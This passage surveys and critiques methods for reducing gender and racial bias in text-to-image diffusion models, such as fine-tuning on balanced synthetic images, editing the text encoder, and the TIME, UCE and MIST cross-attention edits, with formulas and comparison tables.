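A developer can also generate a balanced set of images and continue ordinary denoising training on it, with no special loss. Training on the winning sets alone is a small version of this method. Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, used it at Runway, which makes image and video generators. They combined 57 ethnicities, 170 professions and several ages, genders, clothes and locations into about 89,000 prompts, had GPT-3.5 add descriptive detail, and generated one image per prompt with SDXL. Men and women appeared in roughly equal numbers, and 596 prompts asked for a non-binary person.

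They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on these images, once with captions that named the person's ethnicity and gender and once with captions that left them out. To test the models, they generated 10 images for each of 340 neutral prompts and labelled the images with BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures.

| Model | Women | Light skin | Medium skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
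| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 31% | 81% | 2% | 18% |
| Captions name the groups | 47% | 57% | 12% | 32% |
| Captions omit the groups | 61% | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| SDXL, original | 32% | 91% | 1% | 8% |
| Captions name the groups | 31% | 85% | 2% | 14% |
| Captions omit the groups | 38% | 74% | 14% | 12% |

Fine-tuning on the same images, half of them of women, produced models that generated between 31 and 61 percent women. Training to completion with the denoising loss would reproduce the proportions of the training data, but a short fine-tuning run stops before then, and no part of the loss measures the proportions in the generated images. Omitting the groups from the captions shifted gender more in both models, probably because it ties the neutral wording directly to varied images. This doesn't explain why Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated more than half women, and Esposito and colleagues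 left the difference between the two models to later research. All the percentages are pooled over the 340 prompts, which can hide skew in individual professions.

The mix of training images mattered more than their number. Esposito and colleagues had used ethnicity as a rough stand-in for skin tone, which doesn't guarantee an even spread of tones. When they instead selected 35,600 images with equal numbers of light, medium and dark skin tones, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 39 percent light, 26 percent medium and 34 percent dark. That is much closer to equal than the result with all 89,000 images and the same kind of captions. The figures are rough because BLIP-2, which classified skin tone in both the training images and the generated ones, agreed with the researchers' labels only 63.4 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for gender.

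Fine-tuning preserved image quality better than in Li and colleagues' comparison. Raters preferred the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5's faces to the original's 64.1 percent of the time, and the two models' CLIP scores on general captions were only 0.003 apart (0.2543 and 0.2573). The SDXL images used for training were probably better than what Stable Diffusion 1.5 could generate, whereas Li and colleagues trained SDXL on its own output.

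Synthetic data can also reduce diversity. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025) proposes limiting synthetic or augmented training data as one way to increase the diversity of skin tones, if its explanation for the loss of diversity is correct. A model trained on images generated from neutral prompts would inherit the generator's skew. Runway avoided this by explicitly requesting each group in its prompts, but every person in the training set still looked the way SDXL depicts that group.

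## Changing the text encoder or the prompt vectors

A developer can change only the prompt's vectors and leave the U-Net and the image decoder unchanged, whatever the loss or training data.

This works because the U-Net can already generate the missing groups. The prompt "a female doctor" yields women, "a male doctor" yields men, and the vectors of a neutral prompt lie between the two. As those vectors move toward "female doctor", the noise samples that were already close to producing a woman are the first to switch. The share of women therefore rises gradually and at some point reaches the target.

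Vectors halfway between the two do not seem to produce more faces of ambiguous gender. *LightFair*, which fine-tunes the text encoder, tested this with 100 images of doctors from the original model and 100 from the fine-tuned one. A classifier gave a probability of "man" between 0.45 and 0.55 for 6 of the original model's images and 5 of the fine-tuned model's. The researchers attribute this result to the U-Net, which learned from its training images to steer each image toward one gender or the other.

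### Adapters and soft tokens

Shen and colleagues trained two versions of this approach with their distributional alignment loss. Their main version adds rank-50 LoRA adapters to the text encoder. The adapters change how the encoder processes a prompt, so they can shift the vectors differently for different prompts. This is necessary because occupations are skewed in opposite directions. A constant push toward "female" would make images of mechanics more balanced but images of secretaries even more skewed.

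The other version trains only the five soft tokens placed before the prompt. Each is a vector of 768 numbers, so training adjusts just 3,840 numbers. In CLIP's text encoder, each token can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it, so soft tokens at the start can influence every word of the prompt.

The same five vectors precede every prompt, so they have to change how the encoder represents each occupation rather than simply stand in for the word "female". Although they contain only 3,840 numbers, they reduced gender bias on the 50 unseen test occupations from 0.67 to 0.24, almost as low as with the adapters (0.23). Shen and colleagues cite an earlier method that trained a soft token for one occupation and tested it on only two others. Leaving the soft tokens out of the prompt restores the original model.

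Both versions still need to backpropagate through every sampling step. Methods that work directly on the text vectors avoid this, but they need another way to predict which group the U-Net will generate.

### Removing a gender direction

debiasVL, which Chuang and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks for directions in the space of text vectors that carry a bias and projects them out. In the simplest case, let $m$ and $f$ be the vectors for "male doctor" and "female doctor", and let $g$ be the direction from one to the other, scaled to length one. The method replaces the vector $v$ for "doctor" with

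$$v' = v - (v \cdot g)\,g.$$

The new vector has no component along $g$, so its dot products with $m$ and $f$ are equal, and it is no closer to one gender than the other. The images generated from it can still be biased. When Shen and colleagues applied debiasVL to Stable Diffusion 1.5, gender bias rose from 0.67 to 0.98, meaning the prompts for almost every occupation produced images of only one gender. On 40 free-form prompts taken from image captions, gender bias rose from 0.60 to 0.84.

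*LightFair* reports the opposite effect on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where debiasVL reduced gender bias from 0.85 to 0.43. That version has a different text encoder, with 340 million weights instead of 123 million. The two studies also tested different occupations and worded their prompts differently. Shen and colleagues used "a photo of the face of a doctor, a person", and *LightFair* used "Photo portrait of a doctor, a person". These results don't show which difference reversed the effect, but a developer can't assume that neutral text vectors will give balanced images.

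### Balancing the distances between text and images

*LightFair*, by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and their colleagues, is based on CLIP distances between texts and generated images, rather than between texts alone.

They first checked whether these distances correlate with the skew. For each of 80 occupations, they generated images from prompts that named a gender and averaged the CLIP vectors separately for men and women. They then measured how much closer the vector of the neutral prompt was to one average than to the other. "CEO" was closer to the average for men, and "nurse" to the average for women. They also generated 500 images from each neutral prompt, and occupations with a larger difference in distance tended to have a higher gender bias.

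This makes distance a useful indicator, though a correlation across occupations doesn't prove that moving a vector will change the proportions.

The evidence that the noise-prediction network amplifies the bias is weaker. For six occupations, the researchers found a larger difference in distance among image vectors than among the corresponding text vectors. But text distances and image distances may not share a scale. The image measure also depends directly on the demographic proportions in the images. If 90 percent of the images for "doctor" show men, their average vector will lie close to the average for male doctors for that reason alone.

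Training adjusts rank-50 adapters on the text encoder and repeats four steps:

1. Generate images from prompts that name each group, such as "male doctor" and "female doctor", without tracking gradients.
2. Use an attention calculation between image and text to highlight the person, so that desks and doors count for less.
3. Average the CLIP vectors of each group's highlighted images.
4. Compute three losses and update the adapters.

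Let $t$ be the text vector of the neutral prompt, $t_i$ that of the prompt naming group $i$, and $e_i$ the average image vector of group $i$. Let $\bar{e}$ be the average over all $K$ groups, and $s$ the cosine similarity. The losses are

$$\ell_o = \operatorname{std}_i\, s(t, e_i), \qquad \ell_q = \operatorname{std}_i\, s(t_i, e_i), \qquad \ell_{reg} = 1 - s(t, \bar{e}),$$

where $\operatorname{std}_i$ is the standard deviation over the groups. (The paper calls $s$ a distance, but the third loss only works if $s$ is a similarity, as in the pseudocode.)

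The equal-distance loss $\ell_o$ is zero when the neutral prompt is equally close to every group. For example, if "doctor" has a similarity of 0.27 to the men and 0.23 to the women, the loss is 0.02.

The equal-quality loss $\ell_q$ compares each group's images with the prompt that names the group. It is zero when "male doctor" matches the images of male doctors as well as "female doctor" matches the images of female doctors. But no gradient flows through the images, so an update can reduce this loss by moving the text vectors without improving any image.

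The regularising loss $\ell_{reg}$ keeps the neutral prompt close to the images of the occupation. Without it, training could produce a meaningless vector that is equally far from male and female doctors. The total loss is $\ell_o + \lambda_1\ell_q + \lambda_2\ell_{reg}$, and the best weights in the researchers' tests were $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$.

### Whether equal distances give equal frequencies

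None of these losses measures how often a group appears. *LightFair* justifies the first one with a theorem, which holds that groups appear equally often exactly when the neutral prompt is equally far from each of them. The proof models the probability of group $i$ as

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{-d_i^2/2\rho^2}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k^2/2\rho^2}},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from the neutral prompt's vector to the encoding of group $i$, and $\rho$ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. Two groups with the same distance then have the same probability.

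The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The probabilities follow this formula, which comes from stochastic neighbour embedding, a technique for mapping high-dimensional data.
- The model always generates what the prompt specifies.
- Group and occupation are statistically independent.

The researchers defend only the third at length, noting that they generate equal numbers of images for each group even though gender and occupation are related in the real world. They also prove a version that tolerates a small departure from independence, $\epsilon$. In their training data $\epsilon$ was below 0.01, which would let the shares of two groups differ from 50 percent by only about half a percentage point.

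The proof doesn't need independence. If every image is certain to show a doctor, the probability of "a woman and a doctor" is the same as the probability of "a woman".

The theorem rests almost entirely on the formula, which leaves out the U-Net. If most of the doctors in its training images were men, the U-Net could still favour men when the text vector was equally far from both groups. The failure of debiasVL on Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows that this concern is realistic, although debiasVL balances text vectors against other text vectors rather than against images. The theorem is best understood as a reason to try the loss, and evidence that the loss works has to come from counting the groups in images generated after training.

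Unequal targets expose another gap. For 70 percent men and 30 percent women, the formula requires

$$d_{\text{woman}}^2 - d_{\text{man}}^2 = 2\rho^2 \ln\tfrac{7}{3},$$

but the value of $\rho$ is unknown. The researchers instead multiply each group's distance by an adjustable weight. They tested this on "doctor", for which the original model produced nine men for every woman, with targets of 7:3 and 3:7. A developer would have to find the right weights by trial, whereas the distributional alignment loss takes the target shares as an input.

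### Switching encoders during sampling

Fine-tuning the encoder can harm the images, so *LightFair* uses the original encoder for the sampling steps from $t = T$ down to $\tau$ and the fine-tuned one for the rest. It recommends $\tau = \tfrac{3}{4}T$, which gives the original encoder the first quarter of the steps. Storing a second text encoder adds almost nothing to the sampling time.

They reason that a diffusion model forms the occupation early and the group attributes late. They prove that denoising recovers low-frequency content, such as broad shapes, faster than high-frequency content, such as fine detail, and they treat the occupation as low-frequency and gender as high-frequency. In their filtered images of doctors, gender was almost impossible to distinguish at $0.7T$, and hair and facial features emerged later.

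The researchers found that the fine-tuned encoder reduced bias reliably only if it took over within the first quarter of sampling. When it took over late, the bias was about the same as without it, because the attributes had already formed and were hard to reverse. This result and the recommended switch are hard to reconcile with the account that gender is decided late. If it were, the original encoder could safely guide at least half of the steps.

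The likely explanation is that gender is determined before it becomes visible. Under Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, the clean image accounts for only about 6 percent of the latent's variance at $t = \tfrac{3}{4}T$. A viewer would struggle to recognise anything at that point, but the U-Net may already have fixed a broad outline that suits a man or a woman. Hair length and shoulder shape are broad features too, so the proof about frequencies doesn't establish that gender comes late. The tests support only the narrower claim that the first quarter of the steps matters little for gender. Starting the fine-tuned encoder earlier also reduced bias, but it sometimes added unrelated objects.

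### How well LightFair works

*LightFair*'s main experiments cover six occupations: doctor, CEO, taxi driver, nurse, artist and teacher. For each prompt, the researchers generated 100 images and repeated the measurement five times. They used three racial groups (White, Black and Asian), so the highest possible racial bias was 0.67.

| Model | Attribute | Original bias | Bias with LightFair | Share of the largest group |
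|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender | 0.73 | 0.30 | 87% → 65% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Race | 0.54 | 0.18 | 87% → 51% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Gender | 0.85 | 0.33 | 93% → 67% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Race | 0.63 | 0.40 | 96% → 73% |

The last column converts the average scores into shares, on the assumption that the other groups split the rest equally. The gains are large, but a two-to-one gender split is still unbalanced, and on version 2.1 one racial group still dominates.

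The gains were smaller on prompts that did not follow the training template. On 30 free-form captions about the same six occupations, gender bias fell from 0.61 to 0.48 on version 1.5, and only from 0.33 to 0.29 on a model that uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. Loading the gender and race adapters together on version 1.5 worked better, reducing bias over the six combinations from 0.29 to 0.14. A separate run for age reduced bias from 0.65 to 0.34.

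The ablation, which adds the components step by step, shows that the equal-distance loss isn't enough on its own. The original gender bias was 0.70. The equal-distance and equal-quality losses brought only limited improvements, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. All three losses together reduced the bias to 0.45, and highlighting the person reduced it further to 0.34. Prompts that deliberately asked for uniforms in the background raised the bias to 0.43, but 10 percent more training lowered it to 0.36.

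### The comparison with other methods

*LightFair* also re-measured 15 other methods, several of which change the text encoder or the prompt vectors. SANER removes information about group attributes from CLIP's text features. Fair Mapping passes the text vectors through an added linear network. AITTI trains a small network to produce an extra token suited to each concept, and ITI-GEN learns prompt vectors for each group. *LightFair* re-created SANER, Fair Mapping and AITTI because those methods had no official code.

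The quality gap in the table is the average difference in CLIP score between images of men and images of women for the same prompt. All figures are for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Method | Gender bias | Racial bias | Quality gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.73 | 0.54 | 1.90 |
| SANER | 0.52 | 0.45 | 1.65 |
| Fair Mapping | 0.46 | 0.34 | 2.16 |
| AITTI | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.34 |
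| ITI-GEN | 0.39 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Shen and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.20 | 2.31 |
| *LightFair* | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.99 |

Shen and colleagues' method reduced gender bias, but its quality gap was 2.31, compared with 1.90 for the original model. The increase is smaller than the reported variation of the original score (±0.67), so it is weak evidence that the method makes quality less equal. In the race experiment, the quality gap fell slightly, from 1.60 to 1.41.

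LightFair's own quality scores also warrant some caution, because on version 1.5 its losses use CLIP vectors from the same model that later computes the CLIP scores. Shen and colleagues avoided this overlap. In a user study, 30 participants gave LightFair the highest average fairness rating, 4.3 out of 5, but they agreed little with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement).

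Shen and colleagues reported a gender bias of 0.23 for their text-encoder adapters, well below the 0.38 in this table. The two tests used different occupations and prompt templates, and the LightFair paper lists no separate test occupations.

The comparison probably used a version of Shen and colleagues' method that trains the U-Net as well as the text encoder. The LightFair paper lists 18.26 million trainable parameters for the method. Rank-50 adapters need 8.29 million parameters on the text encoder's attention and feed-forward layers and another 9.96 million on the U-Net's attention layers, which together match the listed total after rounding. A further experiment combined LightFair with "debiased U-Nets", including one from Shen and colleagues' method. The version that trains only the text encoder could not have supplied it, because that version leaves the U-Net unchanged.

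This matters for the claim that LightFair needs only a quarter of the training burden. The paper gives these figures:

| | Trainable parameters | Time per training iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 18.26 million | 14.4 seconds |
| *LightFair* | 3.69 million | 2.42 seconds |
| Ratio | about one fifth | about one sixth |

Neither ratio is a quarter, and adapters on the U-Net may account for much of the difference in parameters. The time of 2.42 seconds also seems far too short to generate the 50 images per group that the pseudocode requires at every iteration. One denoising step took 0.063 seconds, so 2.42 seconds would cover only about 38 steps. LightFair saves computation by not sending gradients through the sampler, but these figures don't reliably show how much.

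### Editing the encoder until the ratio fits

*EMCID* counts the groups, so it does not need a link between distance and frequency. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* to change many concepts at once, such as outdated facts and artists' styles, and adapted it to gender.

The method edits the feed-forward layers of the text encoder. The second matrix in such a layer, $W$, turns an input vector $k$ into an output vector $v$. Xiong and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory that stores a value $v$ for each key $k$. To change what the encoder associates with "doctor", they keep its key and choose a new value $v^*$. The edited matrix minimises

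$$(1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{old}}\|Wk_i - v_i\|^2 + \alpha\sum_{\text{new}}\|Wk_i - v_i^*\|^2.$$

The first sum preserves existing associations, which they estimate from a large set of image captions, and the second inserts the new ones. The default $\alpha = 0.5$ weights the two sums equally. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so the edit itself needs no gradient descent:

$$W^* = W_0 + \alpha\,(V^* - W_0K_1)K_1^{\top}\big[(1-\alpha)K_0K_0^{\top} + \alpha K_1K_1^{\top}\big]^{-1}$$

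Here $W_0$ is the original matrix, $K_0$ and $K_1$ hold the old and new keys as columns, and $V^*$ holds the new values. The bracket limits changes along directions that ordinary captions use heavily. The method applies such an edit to every layer of the encoder except the last.

For gender, Xiong and colleagues found that a weighted average of the values for "male doctor" and "female doctor" can serve as a balanced value for "doctor". They find the weights through a feedback loop:

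1. Optimise one value that makes "doctor" behave like "male doctor" and another that makes it behave like "female doctor". This optimisation compares both the text vectors and the U-Net's noise predictions.
2. Average the two values with equal weights and edit the encoder.
3. Generate images of doctors and measure the share of each gender.
4. If the shares are close enough to the target, keep the value. Otherwise restore the encoder, give more weight to the gender that was too rare, and edit again.

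If women make up 30 percent of the images and the target is 50 percent, the weight for "female doctor" rises by 0.2 times the step size and the weight for "male doctor" falls by the same amount. The step size shrinks each round. The loop works with any target shares and doesn't send gradients through the whole sampling process.

Xiong and colleagues tested EMCID on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 37 professions and 250 images per profession. They measured how far the percentage of women was from 50 and divided by 50, which is the same as the bias score for two groups. When they edited one profession at a time, EMCID lowered the average from 0.62 to 0.23. Unified Concept Editing, which Gandikota and colleagues apply to the cross-attention layers, lowered it to 0.37. With all 37 edits in one model, the average was 0.33 for EMCID and 0.32 for Unified Concept Editing.

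The advantage probably disappears because the feedback loop tunes each profession separately. Adding 36 other edits changes the same matrices again, and the loop doesn't measure the shares afterward. Running another round of feedback on the combined model might restore some of the advantage, but would require generating images for every profession again.

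## Changing the cross-attention layers

A developer can also leave the text encoder unchanged and alter how the U-Net uses its output. In Stable Diffusion, the prompt's vectors enter the U-Net only through the cross-attention layers, so any gender or race associations of a word like "doctor" also enter there. The methods in this section directly edit the key and value matrices of these layers, much as EMCID edits layers of the text encoder.

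### What the keys and values do with a word

For a token with vector $c$, the key $W_Kc$ affects how much attention each image position gives the token, and the value $W_Vc$ is the content the position receives, scaled by its attention weight. If a position gives "doctor" an attention weight of 0.3, adding a vector $\delta$ to the token's value changes what the position receives by $0.3\,\delta$.

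The vector for "doctor" depends on the words before it, so its key and value in "a female doctor" differ from those in "a doctor". If the key and value matrices are changed so that "a doctor" produces a key and value closer to those for "a female doctor", the share of women in the images rises, as it does when the text encoder moves the vector itself.

Keys and values depend on the prompt but not on the noise or the sampling step, so one edit applies to every step of every image. The key and value matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.4's 16 cross-attention layers contain only 2.2 percent of the diffusion model's parameters.

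### TIME: moving one prompt toward another

*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced this kind of edit with a method called TIME. The developer supplies a source prompt, such as "a CEO", and a destination prompt, such as "a female CEO". TIME pairs each token in the source with the same token in the destination. It discards the extra token "female", but the destination prompt's vector for "CEO" still reflects that word.

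Let $c_i$ be a source token's vector, $c_i^*$ its partner in the destination prompt, and $v_i^* = Wc_i^*$ the output that the original matrix $W$ gives for that partner. For every key matrix and every value matrix, TIME finds the new matrix $W'$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \|W'c_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W' - W\|_F^2.$$

The sum pulls the source prompt's output toward the destination's. The other term, which adds up the squared changes to all the entries of the matrix, keeps $W'$ close to the original. Setting the derivative with respect to $W'$ to zero gives

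$$\sum_i (W'c_i - v_i^*)\,c_i^{\top} + \lambda(W' - W) = 0,$$

and collecting the terms that contain $W'$ gives the solution:

$$W' = \Big(\lambda W + \sum_i v_i^* c_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_i c_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse always exists when $\lambda$ is positive. Solving for all the matrices takes about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

The case of a single edited token shows how the edit spreads. The output for any other vector $x$ then changes by

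$$W'x - Wx = \frac{c \cdot x}{\lambda + \|c\|^2}\,\big(v^* - Wc\big).$$

For $x = c$, this is a fraction of the full distance to the destination, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the fraction smaller. Other words move in proportion to their dot product with the edited word. Editing "CEO" therefore barely affects words whose vectors are nearly perpendicular to its vector, but it also changes "manager" if the two words' vectors are similar.

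Orgad and colleagues used $\lambda$ to control gender proportions. For each of 35 professions, the destination prompt named the less common gender. They searched for the $\lambda$ that gave equal shares of women and men for the prompt "A photo of a [profession]". The values ranged from 0.01 for "housekeeper" to 1,000,000 for "clerk". They then tested five other prompts per profession, such as "a nurse laughing", and also edited all the professions at once with a single $\lambda$.

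| Share of women | Original model | One profession edited | All edited at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 4% | 35% | 33% |
| Farmer | 2% | 50% | 33% |
| Lawyer | 29% | 62% | 50% |
| Hairdresser | 72% | 54% | 67% |
| Teacher | 85% | 35% | 25% |
| Housekeeper | 99% | 56% | 83% |
| Average gender bias, 35 professions | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

Separate edits halved the average bias, although images of teachers went from mostly women to mostly men. Part of the remaining bias is sampling noise. Prompts that named a random gender for each image still scored 0.14, which is close to the 0.13 that chance alone would give with 40 images per score.

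The wording of the prompt also limits what one $\lambda$ can achieve. "A painting of a baker" produced 36 percent women and "a baker in the workplace" produced 76 percent, so an edit tuned on one phrase can't balance both.

Editing everything together removed only 0.09 of the bias, because each edit disturbed the others. For example, raising the share of women among software developers also raised it among CEOs. Professions with the same stereotypical gender affected each other most.

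### UCE: adding a list of concepts to preserve

TIME's penalty treats every direction in the matrix alike, so it doesn't protect any particular word. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), by Gandikota and colleagues, replaces it with a list of concepts whose outputs should stay the same. With $E$ as the list of concepts to edit and $P$ as the list to preserve, the new matrix minimises

$$\sum_{c_i \in E}\|W'c_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\|W'c_j - Wc_j\|^2.$$

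The same steps as before give

$$W' = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} W c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

This inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the whole space, which for Stable Diffusion 1 requires at least 768 of them. Gandikota and colleagues therefore also preserve the basis directions, each with a 1 in one coordinate and 0 in the rest. If the preserve list contains only these directions, scaled by $\lambda$, the formula reduces to TIME's.

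A small example shows that protecting one concept can disturb another. Suppose vectors have two coordinates and the old matrix is the identity, so every vector is its own output. The developer wants to send $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0.5)$ and preserve $(0.8, 0.6)$. The output for $(1, 0)$ is the matrix's left column, which must be $(1, 0.5)$. If $b$ is the right column, preserving the other vector requires

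$$0.8\,(1,\,0.5) + 0.6\,b = (0.8,\,0.6), \qquad \text{so} \quad b = (0,\,0.33).$$

The right column is also the output for $(0, 1)$, a concept on neither list. That output falls from $(0, 1)$ to $(0, 0.33)$, even though the concept's vector is perpendicular to the edited one. The edit alone would have raised the preserved concept's second coordinate by 0.4, and the matrix can cancel that increase only by shrinking its output for $(0, 1)$.

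| | Edited concept $(1, 0)$ | Preserved concept $(0.8, 0.6)$ | Unlisted concept $(0, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired output | (1, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| TIME, $\lambda = 0.1$ | (1, 0.45) | (0.8, 0.96) | (0, 1) |
| UCE, two lists only | (1, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.33) |
| UCE with basis directions at weight 0.1 | (1, 0.40) | (0.8, 0.67) | (0, 0.58) |

TIME shifts the similar concept but not the perpendicular one. UCE shifts the perpendicular concept instead, and adding the basis directions spreads the error over all three. With 768 coordinates, the matrix can satisfy both lists far more easily, so side effects should usually be milder. But a concept still isn't explicitly protected unless someone lists it.

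### Finding the proportions by feedback

Where TIME moves a profession toward one gender, UCE can adjust several groups at once. It adds attribute vectors to the concept before computing the target output:

$$v_i^* = W\big(c_i + \alpha_1a_1 + \dots + \alpha_pa_p\big)$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_p$ are the text vectors for attributes such as "male" and "female", and each $\alpha$ sets how strongly that attribute counts. No formula predicts which strengths will give half women and half men, so UCE finds them by trial:

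1. Generate images for each concept on the edit list.
2. Classify the images with CLIP and compute each group's share.
3. If every share is within 5 percentage points of its target, move the concept to the preserve list.
4. For the remaining concepts, set each $\alpha$ in proportion to the gap between the group's desired and current share.
5. Solve for new key and value matrices and return to step 1.

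The printed pseudocode computes the gap as current minus desired share, which has the wrong sign if the step size is positive. Suppose 10 percent of the images for "CEO" show women and the target is 50 percent. Current minus desired is −0.4 for women and +0.4 for men, so the update would subtract "female" and add "male". The loop can correct the skew only if it uses desired minus current or, equivalently, a negative step size.

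Each round starts from the previous round's matrices, so small corrections accumulate until the shares match the desired proportions. These proportions enter the least-squares objective only through its targets, which the loop adjusts after counting the classifier's labels. The classifier therefore doesn't have to be differentiable, and no gradient passes through the sampler.

UCE avoids the heavy computation of direct fine-tuning because solving for the matrices takes less than a minute, but the developer still has to generate new images for every unfinished concept in every round.

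### Results on the listed professions

Gandikota and colleagues generated 250 images for each of 36 professions. The average gender bias fell from 0.67 to 0.22, which is equivalent to a 61 to 39 split. In their tests, TIME reached 0.44, or 0.31 with a preservation term.

The average conceals large differences between professions:

| Profession | Original model | TIME | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
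| Sheriff | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Librarian | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Doctor | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Physician | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Nurse | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Developer | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Clerk | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Counselor | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.40 |

"Doctor" and "physician" mean nearly the same thing, but their final scores are 0.20 and 0.42. A score of 0.51 for "developer" still means three quarters of the images show one gender.

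The loop stops editing a profession only when its measured shares are within 5 points of the target, or a score below 0.10. The final average score is more than twice that limit. "Counselor" began at 0.06, already within the tolerance, but ended at 0.40. One explanation is that the preserve list didn't protect it from edits to other professions. Another is that some professions pass or fail the check by luck. With validation batches of 20 images, for example, a profession with 35 percent women would have about a 7 percent chance of passing each round.

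Combining the gender edits with the removal of artistic styles and nudity raised the average score slightly, from 0.22 to 0.27.

For race, Gandikota and colleagues showed example images but gave no scores, because they considered CLIP too unreliable at classifying race. They also found that balancing one attribute can unbalance another. The prompt "a black person" produced 48 percent men, while "a native american person" produced 96 percent. Adding the "native american" vector to a profession may therefore also increase the share of men.

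### Why other researchers found weaker effects

Three other groups tested UCE. Their results range from about half of the gender bias removed to none:

| Tested by | Model | Test prompts | Gender bias before | After UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | Stable Diffusion | 36 listed professions | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 37 professions, all edited | 0.62 | 0.32 |
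| Shen and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 50 occupations, nearly all unlisted | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Shen and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 40 free-form captions | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| *LightFair* | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 6 occupations | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The choice of occupations probably accounts for much of the gap in the tests by Shen and colleagues. They edited the model with UCE's list of 37 occupations and then measured 50 others. "Salesperson" is the only one of the 50 that also appears in UCE's published results, though a few, such as "legal secretary", contain a word from the list. Their test therefore measures how well the edits carry over to new occupations, while the 0.22 comes from occupations for which the loop had tuned the strengths. The comparison also favours their method, which they trained on 1,000 occupations.

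Differences in prompt wording may have widened the gap. The prompts that Shen and colleagues used for the edit ended with the occupation, as in "a photo of a doctor", while their test prompts continued with ", a person". In the text encoder, the tokens after "doctor" also pick up information about the occupation. UCE edits the output for the last token of each concept, so these later tokens could bring back some of the original association.

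The difference may come from the classifiers. UCE uses CLIP both to adjust the strengths and to measure the result, so a systematic error in CLIP's labels wouldn't show up in the measurement. Shen and colleagues used separately trained face classifiers. Sampling noise matters less, since a balanced model would score about 0.05 with 250 images and 0.10 with 60 images. The definition of the score can't explain the difference, because all these gender scores are equivalent.

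The result from *LightFair* is harder to explain. Four of its six occupations (doctor, CEO, nurse and teacher) are on UCE's list, and they average 0.23 in UCE's own results. If *LightFair* used the same list, occupations missing from it can't be the main reason. The ", a person" at the end of its prompts and the different text encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1 may have contributed, but no experiment separates their effects. Gender bias rose from 0.85 to 0.90, which is about as large as the reported variation (±0.05 and ±0.04), so the result is better evidence that UCE had no effect on gender than that it made the skew worse. Racial bias in the same study did fall, from 0.63 to 0.50.

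In tests by Shen and colleagues, editing race with UCE reduced racial bias only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.40. When they edited gender and race together, racial bias fell to 0.36 but gender bias rose to 0.72.

A developer who uses UCE should therefore list every occupation that matters and, after the last edit, measure all of them again with prompts worded the way users are likely to type them. Later training can also change the edited matrices, since they remain ordinary weights.

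### MIST: editing only the end of the prompt

Yesiltepe, Akdemir and Yanardag (2024) object that UCE depends on a preserve list someone has to compile. For a single profession such as "firefighter", the list supplied with UCE contains 225 other professions. Their method, MIST, has no preserve list and tries to limit side effects by using only the token that marks the end of the prompt.

The end token comes after all the words, so its vector summarises the whole prompt. Yesiltepe and colleagues generated images from the prompt "a woman" but swapped in the end token's vector from "a woman with lipstick". The images gained lipstick, and the faces otherwise stayed much the same. They call such an edit disentangled, meaning it changes one attribute without altering the others.

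Let $\Delta$ be the end token's vector for "a female CEO" minus its vector for "a CEO". MIST minimises

$$\|W'\Delta\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W' - W\|^2,$$

which makes the matrix respond less to the difference between the prompts. The exact solution is

$$W' = W\left(I - \frac{\Delta\Delta^{\top}}{\lambda + \|\Delta\|^2}\right).$$

TIME moves the neutral prompt toward a fixed destination, but this objective moves both prompts toward each other. If the two end-token vectors have equal length and $\lambda$ is close to zero, both outputs meet at the midpoint. An edit carried that far could make explicit requests for a woman less effective. MIST limits this risk by training in small steps and stopping when CLIP classification gives equal shares in 200 images. After TIME's edits toward men, prompts for "a female [profession]" still produced women 99.7 percent of the time.

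To adjust combinations of attributes, MIST includes several difference vectors in the same objective, such as one for each combination of gender and race. It solves for all of them together instead of balancing one attribute after another.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Yesiltepe and colleagues report an average gender bias of 0.13 over 36 professions, compared with 0.22 for UCE. Their method scored 0.14 for "developer", where UCE scored 0.51, but 0.40 for "construction worker", where UCE scored 0.06. Of the 36 UCE scores, 34 are identical to those that Gandikota and colleagues published, so the comparison isn't an independent test of UCE. CLIP was again used both to determine when to stop and to measure the result.

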